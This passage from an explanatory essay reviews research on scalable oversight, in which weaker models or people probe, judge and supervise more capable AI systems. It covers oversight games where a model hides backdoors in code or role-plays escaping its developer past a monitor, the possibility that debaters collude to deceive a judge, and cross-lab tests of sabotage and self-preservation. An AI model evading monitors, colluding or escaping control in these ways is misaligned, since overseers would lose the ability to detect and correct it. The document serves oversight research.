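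Suppose the frontier prober finds 30 real failures from memory and the small one finds 10. If they find 60 and 55 when given the paragraph, the gap has shrunk from 20 to 5, and the small prober mainly lacked facts. If they instead find 60 and 40, the gap is still 20, and the frontier prober must also be better at writing the questions.

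## What this means for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers

Scalable oversight means using people or weaker models to supervise more capable systems. It depends on probing, because a supervisor can't correct a failure it doesn't find or recognise. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws. If the prober triggers 60 of them and the judge recognises half of those, the developer can correct 30. With the same judge, a prober that triggers 80 raises that number to 40, while a judge that recognises 90% raises it to 54 with the original prober.

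Triggering failures and recognising them may both get harder as systems improve. If the jailbreak trend holds, human red-teamers will find fewer failures in more capable targets. If models' mistakes keep becoming more alike, AI judges will recognise fewer of the failures that probers trigger.

### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how often a weaker model would succeed in overseeing a stronger one. It treated oversight as a game between an overseer, called Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini, that tries to get past the overseer. Language models played both roles in four games.

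In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. In Mafia, five Guards have to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a harmful behaviour in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, a role-play narrated by a third model, an AI tries to escape from the company that built it and a monitor tries to stop it.

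The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of games. As in the jailbreak formula, the logarithm of the Guard's odds of winning falls linearly as the gap grows.

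In each game, each model had one rating as a Guard and another as Houdini. For general ability, the team used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. A 400-point gap in those ratings means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times in eleven.

Engels and colleagues assume that a model's skill at a game changes in three stages as its general ability grows. Below some level the model can't play at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises linearly with ability. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows, and its skill stops rising. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

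A gap of 400 points in general ability can therefore produce very different gaps in skill. If each point of ability adds one point of skill to both sides, and the sides are evenly matched at equal ability, the weaker Guard will be 400 points behind and win 9% of games. If the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the two will be level and the Guard will win half. If both players have reached the highest possible skill, the difference in ability won't affect the result.

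### Results of the four games

The team fitted lines to the results and estimated the Guard's chance of success when Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Which role gains more from general ability | Guard's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimated success rate for Debate is barely above the 50% the judge would get by guessing between the two answers. It is far higher than the rates for the other three games, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those.

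Debate is encouraging in one respect, because in the main experiment more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. Debaters argue against each other, so one can expose the other's false claims. But the benefit depended on the questions, and on one set of yes-or-no questions, more capable judges and debaters did only slightly better than less capable ones. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

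Backdoor Code is the game closest to looking for failures, and its 10.0% estimate may be too pessimistic. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers won barely more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the estimate probably comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the tested models. More capable attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. This advantage should stop growing once nearly all backdoors work, but the estimate is based on it continuing to grow.

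The Wargames estimate may also be too pessimistic, because a model that can describe an escape to a narrator might be unable to carry one out. The percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts for real systems, but the differences between the games are more informative, since they depend on whether the overseer can see the relevant evidence and whether extra ability helps the other side hide it.

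### Overseeing in several steps

A developer could also use a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that model to check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The estimates for the four games assume the best number of steps.

Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of ability adds one point of skill in both roles. The formula gives these overall chances of success:

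| Number of steps | Ability gap at each step | If neither role has an advantage at equal ability | If the Guard has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% |

Smaller steps help only if the task favours the overseer. Otherwise, every step adds another chance to fail. Even when the task favours the overseer, eight steps do worse than four, because the gain at each step is too small to make up for the extra steps.

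The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If the models in the chain come from the same developer and have similar training, they may share blind spots. A flaw that gets past the first step would then be likely to get past the second.

### What a weaker supervisor can teach

Supervisors also train stronger models, and this seems to work better when the supervisor and student differ. Goel and colleagues tested all 12 pairings of four weak supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with three strong students (7 to 9 billion). For each of 15 language tasks, the supervisor first learned from correct answers. It then labelled new examples, and the student trained on those labels instead of the correct answers.

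| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The supervisors were small models, but they started out more accurate on the tasks than their students. The students still ended up more accurate than their supervisors. Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors had initially made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between the two models' similarity and the student's gain. The correlation was −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy, so much of the original association came from how much more accurate the supervisors were at the start.

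The gain may have come from the labels helping the student use knowledge it already had, or from complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor knew things the student didn't. To separate the two, Goel and colleagues compared the supervisor's answers with those of the strong model trained on correct answers. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the student got 42.2% right, which suggests that it learned something from the supervisor, though some of its answers may have been lucky. On questions that only the strong model trained on correct answers got right, the student got 71.9% right, so existing knowledge mattered too.

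This is evidence about teaching, which is a different task from finding failures. A student can learn a general pattern from thousands of labels even if many are wrong and nobody knows which, but a developer looking for failures has to know whether a particular answer is wrong.

The averages indicate how hard that would be. If the ceiling counts every question that at least one model got right, then out of 1,000 questions, only the supervisor was right on 29, and only the strong model trained on correct answers was right on 100. The supervisor correctly answered about a fifth of the questions the strong model got wrong. But a developer who trusted the supervisor whenever exactly one of the two was right would be wrong more than three times out of four.

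### Checking answers from another model family

Studies of verification come closer to testing how well models find failures, because the verifier has to decide whether a particular answer is right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. Without an answer key, the models checked their own answers and those of other models, both within their family and from other families.

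The team measured how much a verifier would help if the answering model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 54 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Then 54 of the 70 accepted answers are correct, or 77%, a gain of 17 percentage points over the model's 60% accuracy. The verifier has found 24 of the 40 failures and rejected six correct answers.

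Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and generally largest when they checked models from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, across mathematics, logic, common sense and factual questions. This agrees with the bias Goel and colleagues found in judges.

The results also support the capability view. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly fewer from other families. The best verifier was therefore both capable and unlike the model it was checking, and a weak verifier from another family would meet only the second condition.

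Similarity may not be the only reason self-checking gained so little. Qwen3 models checked their work without being asked in 96% of their answers, and DeepSeek models did so in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check adds little if the first has already caught the obvious mistakes.

*VeriHarness* (2026) describes how a model can still usefully check its own work. It can compare several of its attempts and investigate where they disagree, look up a source for a disputed claim, or work through a list of checks based on past failures. Each method gives the model information or a focus it lacked when it wrote the answer. A developer without a capable outside model could use all three, but comparing attempts won't expose a false belief that appears in every attempt.

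### Combining unreliable judges

If no single judge is good enough, a developer could combine several. The best result for this approach comes from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The paper's system, Weaver, then used 33 judges and reward models (models trained to score answers) to choose one answer to each question.

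| How the researchers chose the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Equal average of the ten highest-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect judge | 91.9% |

Adding nine good reward models to the best one made the result worse when all ten counted equally. Weaver did much better because it gave more weight to accurate judges and discarded some poor ones. It multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a ratio for each judge's verdict:

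share of right answers that get this verdict / share of wrong answers that get it.

Suppose a good judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3. A poor judge accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so its rejection multiplies those odds by 0.8. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the good judge accepts it while three poor ones reject it, the odds become 3 × 0.8³, or 1.54. A majority vote would reject this answer even though it has a 61% chance of being right.

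Weaver estimates most of this without an answer key, using how often the judges agree. If their mistakes are independent, as it assumes, judges that often agree are probably accurate. But judges can also agree because they share a mistake, and the method would then give them too much weight.

The judges were "weak" because they were unreliable, not because they were much less capable than the model they checked. They had up to 72 billion parameters, and the answering model had 70 billion. In a smaller test, judges with at most 8 billion parameters checked an 8-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy to 70.0%, compared with 57.2% from choosing the most common answer. Neither test shows that a group of small judges can check a much more capable model. Choosing the best of 100 answers is also easier than deciding whether a single answer is wrong, because the judges only have to compare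 answers.

Kohli found far less benefit from combining judges. On three sets of sentence-reasoning questions, the panel of nine scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while its best member scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. The best member wasn't the same model each time, so a developer couldn't have picked it in advance. Methods that weighted the judges by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost because its members shared mistakes, even with the correct answers available.

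The results likely differ in part because of how much the judges varied in accuracy. Success rates in the Weaver study differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so identifying the good judges could help a lot. On the first of Kohli's question sets, every judge had an error rate between 28% and 36%. Weighting can reduce the influence of bad judges, but it doesn't help when no judge has the knowledge a question requires.

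Kohli's judges were also sometimes wrong when they all agreed. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions in the first set, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. A developer who sent only disagreements to human experts would have missed these mistakes.

### When a weaker model makes a group worse

Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote is right if the good judge is right and at least one other agrees, or if the good judge is wrong and both others are right. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36, or about 79%. Adding the two weaker judges therefore reduces accuracy by 11 percentage points, even though both are better than guessing and their errors are independent.

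Discussion can also spread a weak member's mistakes. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models answer questions, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The groups combined GPT-4o mini with the generally weaker Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These models worked together towards an answer, whereas debaters in the oversight game argued for opposite sides.

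These are the average results over five runs of 100 questions, before and after discussion:

| Group | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Mistral | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
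| One of each | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Discussion sometimes helped a mixed group, but usually not enough to match its best member. GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6% and 93.2% on two tasks. Five mixed groups that included it were tested on those tasks and a third on common sense. Only one of their 15 results after discussion was higher than GPT-4o mini's own score, by 1.4 points, which could be chance. Wynn and colleagues found that models often gave up correct answers after reading another model's reasoning.

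Small judges show the same pattern. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The best scored 89.55% alone, and three-judge votes drawn from the top five improved on this by only 0.06 percentage points. Discussion lowered accuracy in every set-up they tried. But these judges could see the correct answer, and a model with 4 billion parameters came within two points of the best one. As with knowledge probing, outside evidence helped small models more than working with other models did.

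*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six answers from six different models with six answers from the best one, which is similar to the developer's choice between a second prober and another run of the first. In both cases, another model combined the six into a final answer. On a test of following instructions, both methods improved on a single answer from the best model, but repeating the best model helped more. The single answer won 53.1% of comparisons against a reference model, the mixture won 59.1%, and the repeated best model won 65.7%.

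Mixing models beat repeating a single model only when the researchers designed a test for it by combining tasks on which different models were strongest. Even then, only two mixtures came out ahead, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. In more than 200 experiments, both quality and variety improved the results, but variety usually couldn't make up for a loss of quality. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) similarly found that discussion groups of different models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seldom beat the best group of a single model.

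Tieman and Markou found that diversity helped, but they compared groups whose members were equally accurate. Groups chosen for structural difference answered 72.4 of every 100 questions correctly, compared with 71.6 for the other groups, and gave fewer wrong answers. When at least four of five members had to agree, the more varied groups left more questions unanswered. This could be useful in oversight if people are available to examine those questions.

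Adding a weaker prober is less risky than adding a weaker judge. If the judge is reliable, a prober's unsuccessful attempts cost money but don't remove failures that others have found. A weaker judge can outvote a better one, or its arguments can lead the better one to change a correct verdict.

A developer can avoid both problems by letting any judge flag an answer for human review, but this raises more false alarms. Suppose a target gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. A strong judge flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so it finds 90 real failures and raises 90 false alarms. A weaker, independent judge flags 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Together they would find 96 real failures and raise 414 false alarms, so people would have to review 324 more right answers to find six more failures.

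### Who should test the strongest systems

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and published the results together that August. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, the aim was partly to reveal blind spots in each company's internal tests. The tests covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily).

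Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned, but several gave cause for concern. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out that the two companies' reports aren't directly comparable because each company used its own procedures.

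The exercise shows that rivals can test each other, but it is weak evidence that a different AI model finds different failures. An outside company also brings its own staff, scenarios and definition of a failure, and any of these could expose something new. To measure the benefit, each company would have to record which failures it already knew about, then count how many new ones the other company found. It would also need to know how many more its own testers would have found with the same extra effort.

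Anthropic describes a later study, conducted with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, that compared models from more developers on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, as did some models from the same company. The researchers used these differences to find contradictions and ambiguities in the written rules that tell a model how to behave. Disagreement could point to a fault in the rules even if neither response was clearly wrong, so it was useful without an answer key.

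Outside testers aren't always independent at every stage. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside organisations testing Google DeepMind's models chose their own methods, but DeepMind paid them, and its experts rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. The testing was therefore more independent than the assessment of its results, where independence matters more. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a varied set of outside testers.

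When a program can check whether an attack succeeded, the developer's own strongest model is a good first choice of attacker. In the Google DeepMind tests, a copy of Gemini 4 Argon broke Argon more often than any other attacker did. A developer can also train its model to attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and let it read the target's reasoning.

When the verdict depends on a model's knowledge or judgment, the developer has more reason to use a judge built by someone else. The most promising judge is a rival's leading model, which may be nearly as capable, if tests on questions with known answers show that it makes different mistakes.

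Outside judges also can't remove the need for human experts. Researchers can correct an AI judge's bias by comparing some of its verdicts with expert ones. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, this can at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed. If a reliable estimate of the failure rate would take 1,000 expert verdicts without an AI judge, it would still take at least 500 with such a judge.
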